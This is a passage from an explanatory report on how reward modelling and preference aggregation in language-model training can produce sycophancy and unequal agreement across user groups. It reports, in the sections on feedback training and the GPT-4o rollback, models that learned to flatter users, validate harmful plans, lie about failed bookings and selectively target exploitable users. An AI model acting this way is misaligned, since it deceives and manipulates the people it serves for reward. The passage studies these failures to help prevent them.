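A company could reduce this problem by asking authors to add a short note about what they wanted from the answer. Independent raters would then judge whether an answer is true, while authors could still say whether it is clear and polite.

### When each group only rates its own prompts

The way a company assigns prompts also determines what it can learn from the ratings later. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of confounding, in which something about the rater affects both the prompt and the choice between answers. Separating the rater's tastes from the effect of the prompt requires overlap, meaning that every kind of rater has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and answer:

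$$0 < P(x, y, y' \mid c) < 1$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $c$ is the kind of rater. Nobody can collect ratings of every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the condition so that it only has to hold for combinations of the features that influence choices, such as topic, length and accuracy.

Their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, described above, shows what happens as overlap disappears. Anthropic's raters had judged requests for help only for helpfulness, and attempts to provoke harmful answers only for harmlessness, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had generated the missing judgements for a 2024 paper. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of prompts that matched the rater's objective ranged from 50%, where prompts and objectives were fully mixed, to 100%, where they always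 went together, as in the original data.

They trained three reward models on each set, each taking the text and the rater's objective as input. The basic model fed both into a single network. A two-headed model built a shared internal summary of the text, then scored it separately for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the rater's objective from the summary, while the summary was trained to make that prediction fail. The prompt's type revealed the objective in most of the training data, so making the prediction fail meant discarding information about the type while keeping whatever else predicted raters' choices.

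The crucial test used mismatched prompts, such as a request for help judged for harmlessness.

| Training prompts that matched the rater's objective | Basic model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The percentages show how many mismatched comparisons each model predicted correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model did best when the training data included at least a few mismatched prompts. With none, it did slightly worse than the basic model. A more sophisticated reward model can make better use of a little overlap, but it can't make up for having none.

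Meanwhile, accuracy on matched prompts rose as overlap decreased. For the adversarial model, it went from 66.3% with full mixing to 68.4% with none. A company that tested its reward model only on more data of the same kind would therefore prefer the model that had learned least about how raters judge unfamiliar prompts.

Raising the share of mismatched prompts from zero to 10% gave the adversarial model more than half the improvement it got from full mixing. This suggests that randomly assigning even a small share of prompts could help with an agreement gap. The result may not carry over exactly, because the objectives in the experiment were explicit and sharply different, whereas a company doesn't know in advance how much each rater likes agreement.

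Mixing the raters also can't separate features that occur together in the prompts and answers. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a single rule for every choice, in which following instructions made up three quarters of an answer's reward and truthfulness one quarter. When these qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly on examples where they conflicted. When their correlation was 0.9, accuracy on conflicting examples fell to 57.8%, although it was still 67.6% on examples like those in training. This problem is realistic, since the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

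An answer that agrees with a true claim is also true, so agreement and truth often go together too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset with many valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even if raters favoured the agreeing answers for good reasons. If only group A's claims were mostly true, cue A could become a shortcut for rewarding agreement, much as in the earlier example of raters' shared mistakes. A company should therefore include false claims from every group as well as mixing its raters.

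### Training on thumbs-up buttons

Deployed users are the extreme case of author-coupled rating. They write their own prompts, usually mean what they say, and live with the consequences. They also choose whether to rate. If people who dislike correction rate more often, the ratings will exaggerate how much users as a whole like agreement. Companies still have good reasons to use the data, because it costs nothing and shows what their customers enjoy.

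Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how this can go wrong for some users and not others. They trained chat models on feedback from simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing.
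- In booking conversations, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it.
- In advice conversations, users were undecided about trying something risky, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, users with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asked leading questions.

In most settings, Llama 3 8B played both the user and the assistant. The simulated user scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if the user had pressed thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The updated assistant held new conversations, and the process repeated.

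When harmful behaviour could win good feedback from every simulated user, the model learned it in all four settings within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of smoking, and agreed strongly with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues did not set out to compare the four political outlooks, so the political result shows only that the model agreed more with everyone.

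The therapy setting produced something much closer to an agreement gap. Williams and colleagues mixed exploitable users, who rewarded the model for endorsing their harmful plans, with users who rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, and the exploitable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to validate their plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, two users had almost identical profiles and messages except for their character traits, and the model encouraged one and cautioned the other.

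The theory is consistent with the finding that 2% of users could have this effect. If a model can distinguish the users who reward validation from the other 98%, it gets the most reward by treating the two groups differently instead of compromising between them. A small group has less influence only when the model can't identify its members or when there are too few ratings to learn from.

The model could also learn to target users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with exploitable users liking red and the others blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may initially make the model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user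 began with identical messages, so the model could only distinguish them as the conversation went on. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

With 2% of users exploitable, public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, and the trained model scored no worse than the original. When all users were exploitable, adding conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all.

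The experiment shows that training on user feedback can turn a difference in what users reward into a difference in how the model treats them. It doesn't show that real groups of users differ in this way, because the researchers wrote the difference into the simulation. They also wrote in profiles that revealed exactly who would reward validation, whereas a real user's dialect or politics would be a much weaker clue. Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They did not use real users because repeatedly deploying the models would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. No later experiment appears to have repeated the test with real users.

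Williams and colleagues also point out that, unlike with users, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. The main exception is when raters chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because their messages reveal something about them. Author coupling therefore gives the model clues about who will be judging, as well as letting people judge corrections of their own mistakes.

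### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known real-world case of feedback training gone wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

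OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account supports the idea that users reward agreement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

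The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used the product. If people enjoy agreement, a more sycophantic model will do well on all of these. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because users had responded positively.

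The episode is evidence of general sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurement of whether the update agreed more with some users than with others, and its overall ratings couldn't have shown this. It did say that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Later research adds to the concern about memory. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' profile experiment, described earlier, putting an invented user's own profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, and from about 28% to 46% in GPT-4o. Adding somebody else's profile made little difference on average. That experiment didn't compare groups of users either, but it shows that a model can become more agreeable when it has information about the user. OpenAI's response to the rollback included plans for more personalisation. To find out whether the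 update had also created an agreement gap, the company would have had to send both versions of GPT-4o the same false claims with different user cues.

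## Combining the ratings of people who disagree into one score

With any raters and any prompts, some raters will disagree about which of two answers is better, but a reward model gives each answer a single score. Even if nobody at the company chose a rule for resolving these disagreements, fitting the score applies one that is close to an eighteenth-century voting method.

### Fitting a reward model is a form of voting

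Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects raters' choices, such as who they are, is missing from the reward model's input. They call this hidden context. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \operatorname*{average}_{y'}\; P(y \succ y')$$

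Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent method for elections, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below them.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training stops adjusting an answer's reward $r(y)$ when the average win rate that the reward model predicts for it matches the average win rate in the data:

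$$\operatorname*{average}_{y'}\; \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs whose two answers come independently from the same source.

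Suppose raters compare three answers to the user who wants antibiotics for flu: one that agrees, a gentle correction and a blunt correction. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank the agreeing answer first, the gentle correction second and the blunt one last. The other 45% rank the gentle correction first, the blunt one second and the agreeing answer last.

| Answer | Wins against agreeing | Wins against gentle | Wins against blunt | Borda count | Fitted reward |
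|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Gentle correction | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Blunt correction | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers the agreeing answer to each of the others, but the gentle correction gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, training at $\beta = 2$ makes it give the gentle correction 72% of the time and the agreeing answer 25%. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda, which rewards answers that most people find acceptable and marks down divisive ones. The compromise is also the correct answer here, though critics complain that Borda favours blandness.

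The result depends on which answers were available. Without the blunt correction, the agreeing answer beats the gentle one 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. This suggests that an agreement gap could arise even if the same raters, with the same views, judged the answers to both groups. If the starting model wrote blunt corrections to group A but not to group B, the raters could rank the gentle correction highest for A and the agreeing answer highest for B.

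Near-duplicate answers cause a similar problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a lightly reworded copy of one answer can noticeably change the rewards that standard training gives to the others. Language models often produce such copies. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, and in a small test with AI raters it made the rewards much more stable. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

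Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% in the example claimed to prefer the blunt correction to the gentle one, the gentle correction's count would fall to 45%, the blunt one's would rise to 50%, and their favourite would win with 55%. Visitors to a public voting site might do this, though paid raters have little reason to.

Other rules would choose a different answer. Some companies reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. The agreeing answer would come first because it wins both of its contests.

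A real reward model can also violate unanimity, the principle that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher. Every standard voting rule, including Borda, respects this principle. But a reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce all its scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models which score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features sometimes reverse a unanimous preference to fit other comparisons better. So even if every rater preferred the correction on some of group A's prompts, the model might still score it below the other answer.

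### What a vote leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

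An answer's Borda count equals its average position in each rater's own ranking, measured as a percentile. A last-place answer therefore counts the same whether the rater finds it dangerous or slightly annoying. This isn't always a defect, since a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would also give more power to extremists.

Differences in how strongly raters feel can produce an agreement gap. Suppose some raters gain 1 unit of utility (satisfaction) when the model agrees with a false claim instead of correcting it, perhaps because the reply is pleasant to read. The rest lose 3 units because they see that agreeing might hurt someone. Raters always pick the answer they prefer. Of the raters who judge group A's prompts, 60% gain and 40% lose. For group B's prompts, 45% gain and 55% lose.

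| | Group A's prompts | Group B's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of agreeing | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2 |
| Result of the vote | Agreement wins, 60 to 40 | Correction wins, 55 to 45 |
| Agreement after training on the votes | 49.1% | 22.3% |
| Agreement after training on average utility | 11.4% | 3.7% |

The last two rows use the same starting point, 30% agreement and $\beta = 2$. Under the same rule, the model flatters group A and corrects group B, even though its agreement leaves raters of both groups' prompts worse off on average. Agreement is the better answer only when more than 75% of raters gain from it, but it wins the vote when more than 50% do. If the share for a group is between 50% and 75%, the vote picks the worse answer.

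If the company somehow knew every rater's utility and used the average as the reward, the model would agree far less with everyone, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 8. Some gap would remain because group A's raters still dislike agreement less on average. Maximizing average utility also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If 80% of raters gained 1 when the model agreed with a false claim and 20% lost 3, agreeing would have an average utility of +0.2, so even a perfectly measured average would reward the false answer.

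Votes alone don't determine those utilities. The vote would still be 60–40 if the minority lost only 0.1, and agreement would then have an average utility of +0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a case with only two answers and two raters who sometimes choose inconsistently.

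The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition may roughly hold when raters differ over small matters of style. It is unlikely to hold when the user makes a false claim, since raters may be divided about an answer that agrees with the user while nearly all of them find the correction acceptable.

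### Detecting hidden differences

A company can check for hidden context before deciding what to do about it, using Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning. This method replaces the single score for each answer with a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a set of fixed score levels. If raters are split over an answer, its range should be wide, even with unlimited data.

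To summarize a whole dataset, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means that the text of the answers explains all the variation in utility, and lower values mean that hidden factors account for more of it. The mean-and-variance version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness ratings and 0.77 on its harmlessness ratings. When the researchers combined the two sets without labeling which ratings were which, $r^2$ fell to 0.53.

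The ranges can also guide training. The researchers scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, so an answer had to satisfy both kinds of rater to score well. With the version that uses fixed levels, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to provoke harm, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. In the flu example, this scoring method would count against the agreeing answer for both groups, because a large minority in each group strongly dislikes it.

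An investigation of agreement could usefully compare the ranges of agreeing and correcting answers, separately for prompts with each user cue. A wide range for agreeing answers would show that raters are divided over flattery, but not which raters favour it. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that the method describes each item separately and so doesn't track people's persistent tastes across judgements. They consider this less serious for single chatbot replies than for tasks with many steps, but an auditor would need to track those tastes to find out whether the same raters repeatedly reward agreement.

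The method also needs enough different answers. If raters compare only one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, a 60–40 split could mean that every rater weakly prefers agreement, or that 60% firmly prefer it and 40% firmly prefer correction. Comparisons with other answers are necessary to tell these cases apart.

### How much average utility is lost

Real raters are inconsistent, and this gives a little of the missing information back. People rarely pick an answer they hate, but often pick one they find only slightly worse, so the frequency of their choices reflects the strength of their preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this to calculate how much average utility a training method could lose by relying on comparisons. They scale each rater's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers the first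 of two answers with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_1 - u_2)\big)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are that rater's utilities for the two answers. The larger $\eta$, the more consistently raters choose what they like. (Gölz and colleagues call this number $\beta$, but it describes the raters and is not the optimisation strength.) If someone would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

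In the example of the raters who gain 1 or lose 3, if those four units span the whole scale and $\eta = 4.6$, raters who gain would pick the agreeing answer 76% of the time, and raters who lose would pick it 3% of the time. Agreement would win only 47% of comparisons for group A and 36% for group B, and the trained model would agree with them 25% and 12% of the time. The raters' inconsistency cuts the gap between the groups from 27 points to 13, because raters with mild preferences choose less consistently. Agreement wins most of group A's comparisons again once $\eta$ passes about 6.3.

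Distortion is the best average utility any allowed model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that training actually produces, in the worst case over all possible populations of raters. A distortion of 1 would be perfect and 2 would mean losing half. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

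which is about 2.34 at $\eta = 4.6$. The proof imagines a small minority who love one particular answer and a large majority who care very slightly about the others. If the sizes of the groups are right, every answer wins half its comparisons, and nothing in the data reveals which one the minority loves.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It learns how often raters prefer any answer to any other, rather than giving each answer a score. It then treats training as a game between two chat models, each rewarded for producing answers that raters prefer to the other's, and looks for a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. This avoids forcing preferences into a ranking when none fits. For example, if most raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the resulting model gives each of the three some of the time.

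| Method | Distortion if training can move any distance from the starting model | Distortion if training must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$, the best possible | About $\eta/2$, the best possible |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

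The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the chat model can give. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly everyone loves answer c, likes answer a a little and gets nothing from answer b, while a tiny minority loves b. Almost all the comparisons are against c, and both a and b nearly always lose. But b loses slightly less often because a few raters love it, so it gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never writes c and training must stay close to that model, only a and b are realistic options, and RLHF favors b even though almost nobody likes it.

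In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF does much better than this suggests. One of them, Nika Haghtalab, had also worked on the original result. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards and found that, in a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta$ times a measure of the mismatch. When the compared answers come from the starting model's distribution, the distortion is proportional to $\eta$, as it is for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. The exponential case therefore looks like a warning about reusing old comparisons. A company that has raters compare fresh answers from the model it is about to train should mostly avoid the problem.

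### Why a good average can hide a gap

The debate over distortion concerns average utility for a given prompt, and a method could do well by that standard and still produce the largest possible agreement gap. Suppose the raters who gain 1 or lose 3 choose consistently, and there is no limit on how far training can move the model. On the scale from 0 to 1, a correction has a utility of 0.75 for everyone, and an agreeing answer has a utility of 1 for those who gain and 0 for those who lose. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or Nash learning would all agree with group A every time and never agree with group B. The distortion would be 0.75/0.6, or 1.25, on group A's prompts and 1, the best possible value, on group B's, while the agreement gap would be 100 points.

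Nash learning can even be more sycophantic than RLHF. In the example with three answers, a majority prefers the agreeing answer to each of the others. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning would therefore always give that answer, whereas RLHF would give the gentle correction. Nash learning's better worst-case guarantee doesn't establish which method is more accurate on a particular false claim.

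Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when people differ, and they leave fairness as an open question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explicitly separates the total welfare that RLHF loses from the welfare it shifts between people. It proves that, at the end of RLHF training, the welfare effects of slightly increasing the weight on each source of ratings average to zero. The effect for an individual source may not be zero, so giving more weight to one person's ratings could improve overall welfare while giving more weight to another's could reduce it.

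In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate training a system to choose which coffee to serve. Compared with serving coffees at random, methods that learned one policy for everyone, including Nash learning, raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the group that fell furthest short of the best it could have had, distortion, which measures that shortfall, was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random.

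Groupwise learning from human feedback keeps a separate recommendation for each group and blends them for people who belong to several. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In theory, it gives each group named in advance the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, but it requires data on who belongs to which group, both in training and when serving users. A chat app could take that data from a stored profile.

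A method can serve every group better and still treat the groups unequally. If the named groups included A and B, with the same preferences as in the example, the method would learn to flatter A and correct B. It compares each group's results with the best fixed policy for that group, but doesn't compare how it treats different groups.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A maximin objective takes a different approach and trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst:

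$$\max_{\text{model}}\; \min_{\text{group}}\; \big(\text{average reward for that group}\big)$$

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that training on a single reward serves a group worse when the group is smaller and its tastes are more distinctive. In a demonstration with film reviews, most raters wanted a positive tone and a minority wanted short texts. The model learned the positive tone but no preference for short texts.

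The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, finds which one best fits each rater's choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. Raters in the same group have similar tastes but may have nothing else in common. Training then maximizes the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

A maximin objective could close an agreement gap caused by the make-up of rater pools, because the minimum doesn't depend on how many raters are of each kind. Suppose the method identifies two kinds of raters, those who gain 1 from agreement and those who lose 3, and both kinds judge group A's and group B's prompts, but in different proportions. Applied to each prompt, the objective would produce the same rate of agreement for both groups of users.

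If a model is trained to maximize the average reward of whichever group of raters is worse off, how often it agrees with users depends on where each group's zero point is set. Suppose both groups give a correction a reward of 0, while one gives agreement 1 and the other gives it −3. Any agreement hurts the second group, so the model never agrees. Adding 3 to both of the second group's rewards leaves its preference just as strong, but the model now does best by agreeing 75% of the time, which gives each group an average of 0.75. Comparisons can't settle which set of numbers is right, because they reveal only differences between rewards. Whoever sets the zero points therefore decides how sycophantic the model will be, perhaps without realizing it.

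The outcome is different when the groups are made up of users. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted DPO to give more weight to whichever group's preferences the model currently predicts worst. Every comparison needs a group label, which is also included in the prompt so the model can learn to answer each group differently. On a dataset of opinions from several countries, this improved results for the worst-served group and reduced the differences between groups. The researchers warn that focusing on the worst-served group may lower average performance.

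This kind of protection could easily widen an agreement gap. Suppose 95% of the ratings concern group A's prompts, where raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, and 5% concern group B's, where they prefer it 45% of the time. Ordinary training might neglect the small group and learn the overall rate of just over 59%. The model would then agree with both groups about 48% of the time. If the new objective made the model fit both groups' ratings, it would agree with group A 49% of the time and with group B 22%. It would reflect the judgements on group B's prompts much better, but the agreement gap would grow from zero to 27 points.

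In that case, the fairer treatment of ratings also makes the model more accurate for group B, so going back to the old method would be a poor way to close the gap. If the figures were reversed, protecting the small group would mean flattering it more. Before using such an objective, a company would have to decide whether to respect a group's taste for agreement as a preference or correct it as an error, because none of these methods determines which it is.

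### Asking raters for more than one choice

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues describe research on objectives that favour broad approval over benefits for one side. One comparison per rater isn't enough for these objectives, because an even split could come from a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets or from one that is bitterly divided. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out what kinds of rater there are and how common each is, if their tastes follow a fairly simple pattern. The company has to know which two comparisons came from the same person, which is another reason to give each rater a code.

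Response times may also help, since people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. The most direct method is to have raters grade how strong each preference is, as on Anthropic's early rating screen, and to keep the grades for training. In the flu example, raters who gained 1 would mark a slight preference for agreement, and those who lost 3 would mark a strong preference for correction. The grades would then show that the majority had less at stake. But grades are only comparable if raters use the scale the same way, and anyone who wanted more influence could mark every preference as strong.

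## Training that keeps raters' disagreement or learns each user's taste

More detailed ratings help only if training uses the detail. Disagreement-aware training keeps the spread of raters' judgements instead of reducing it to one label. Personalised training learns what each user likes and adapts answers to that user. Researchers often call both approaches pluralistic, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that success at one is not evidence of success at the other. A model can predict one person's favourite answer without representing the range of views in a population, or represent that range without suiting any particular person.

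The two approaches also need different data. Measuring disagreement requires several people to rate the same pair of answers, while learning a person's taste requires many ratings from that person. PRISM has about 46 ratings per participant but only one rater per prompt, so it suits only personalised training.

### Keeping every rating

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on each rater's choice separately. If two of three raters prefer the first answer, the reward model gets three examples, two pointing one way and one the other. A soft label has the same effect in a single example. It records the share $p$ of raters who preferred the first answer, and the penalty becomes

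$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

which is smallest when the reward model predicts exactly the share $p$. Many datasets store only the majority's choice. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, several high-profile projects trained on such labels alone and treated the splits as noise.

This choice can make a large difference to an agreement gap. If three raters judge each pair in the earlier worked example with separate raters for each group, the results at $\beta = 2$ are:

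| What the company keeps | Apparent preference for agreement (A / B) | Model agrees after training (A / B) | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three choices, or a soft label | 65% / 45% | 60% / 22% | 37 points |
| The majority's choice | 72% / 43% | 74% / 19% | 55 points |
| Only the pairs on which all three agree | 86% / 35% | 95% / 11% | 83 points |

Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree exaggerates the majority's preference. Three of group A's raters will unanimously prefer agreement 27% of the time and correction only 4% of the time, so keeping only unanimous choices turns a moderate preference into one of more than six to one. Keeping all the choices avoids widening the gap between groups, but doesn't close it, because their raters do differ.

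### Five ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested this with the toxicity ratings from their survey. They prepared the ratings in five ways and trained the same seven models on each version. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with scores from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The label counts below are estimates based on the dataset's size and overall rate of disagreement.

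| Method | Change in toxicity | Approximate number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority's rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. But the amount of data could explain part of the result, because keeping all ratings gave the models about three times as many labels as a majority vote and about twenty times as many as full consensus.

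The three methods in the middle of the table should each produce one label per answer, so they make a fairer comparison. Averaging clearly did better than the other two, but even that advantage may have little to do with minority views. Each answer had about three raters using a five-point scale, so they would often have given three different scores. A majority vote that breaks ties at random then amounts to picking one rater at random, which may be why those two methods had such similar results. An average is less noisy because it uses all the scores.

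A finer rating scale also helped. When the researchers collapsed the five-point scale, the reduction in toxicity shrank to 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The experiment measured toxicity, so its result may not carry over to sycophancy. In the worked example, discarding disagreement makes the model more sycophantic towards group A but less so towards group B, because most of group B's raters prefer the correction. Whether keeping disagreement makes a model more accurate depends on which answer most raters prefer.

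### Modelling several raters at once

A soft label shows that 35% of raters preferred the correction, but not whether the same people prefer corrections every time. A multi-rater model can show this because one network processes the prompt and answer, then feeds a separate output for each rater, trained only on that person's judgements. In 2022 work cited by Ali and colleagues, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran predicted individual judgements this way. A company could use the outputs to estimate which raters would prefer agreement to correction in pairs they had never judged.

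This requires enough ratings from each person, and Ali's participants scored only five answers each. The company still has to combine the outputs to train one chat model. If it counts them as votes and keeps only the winner, it loses the disagreement at that point instead.

Halpern and colleagues train a small set of weighted reward models to reflect raters' disagreement without tracking individual raters. For every pair of answers, the combined weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it, which they call pairwise calibration. If 65% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them, reward models with 65% of the weight should score the agreeing answer higher.

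The researchers build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on how the raters split on each pair. For each later model, they subtract the set's current split from the raters' actual split and train on the difference, so the new model concentrates on the pairs that the set gets most wrong. After each addition, they readjust all the weights.

The researchers tried this on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 ratings per pair, though one dataset's ratings came from models instead of people. In many cases, two to four reward models matched how the raters split better than any single reward model could, and the improvement tapered off at about six. This comparison assumes that a single reward model picks one answer in each pair. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can also predict a 65–35 split, but the chat model trained on it will lean further towards the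 favoured answer as $\beta$ grows.

With a calibrated set of reward models, a company trains one chat model for each. It can then show users several answers, combine them into one, or pick a chat model at random according to the weights. Random selection would limit how much training amplifies the difference between raters. In the worked example, if each chat model always gives the answer its reward model prefers, the system agrees with group A 65% of the time and with group B 45%. This 20-point gap stays the same however hard the company trains, while ordinary RLHF produces a 67-point gap at $\beta = 4$. Average agreement would be 55%, compared with 41% under ordinary RLHF at $\beta = 2$.

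Matching the population is also the wrong goal for a factual question. If a third of raters think antibiotics cure flu and choose answers accordingly, a calibrated system will endorse the mistake about a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be inappropriate on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer is often safer. They also prove that a company can remove reward models that reflect extreme views while reducing calibration only to a limited extent. But this wouldn't remove a mistake that a third of raters share, because a view that common isn't extreme.

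A good match overall can also hide large errors for particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of a second, equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split. A company therefore has to check calibration separately for prompts with each user cue.

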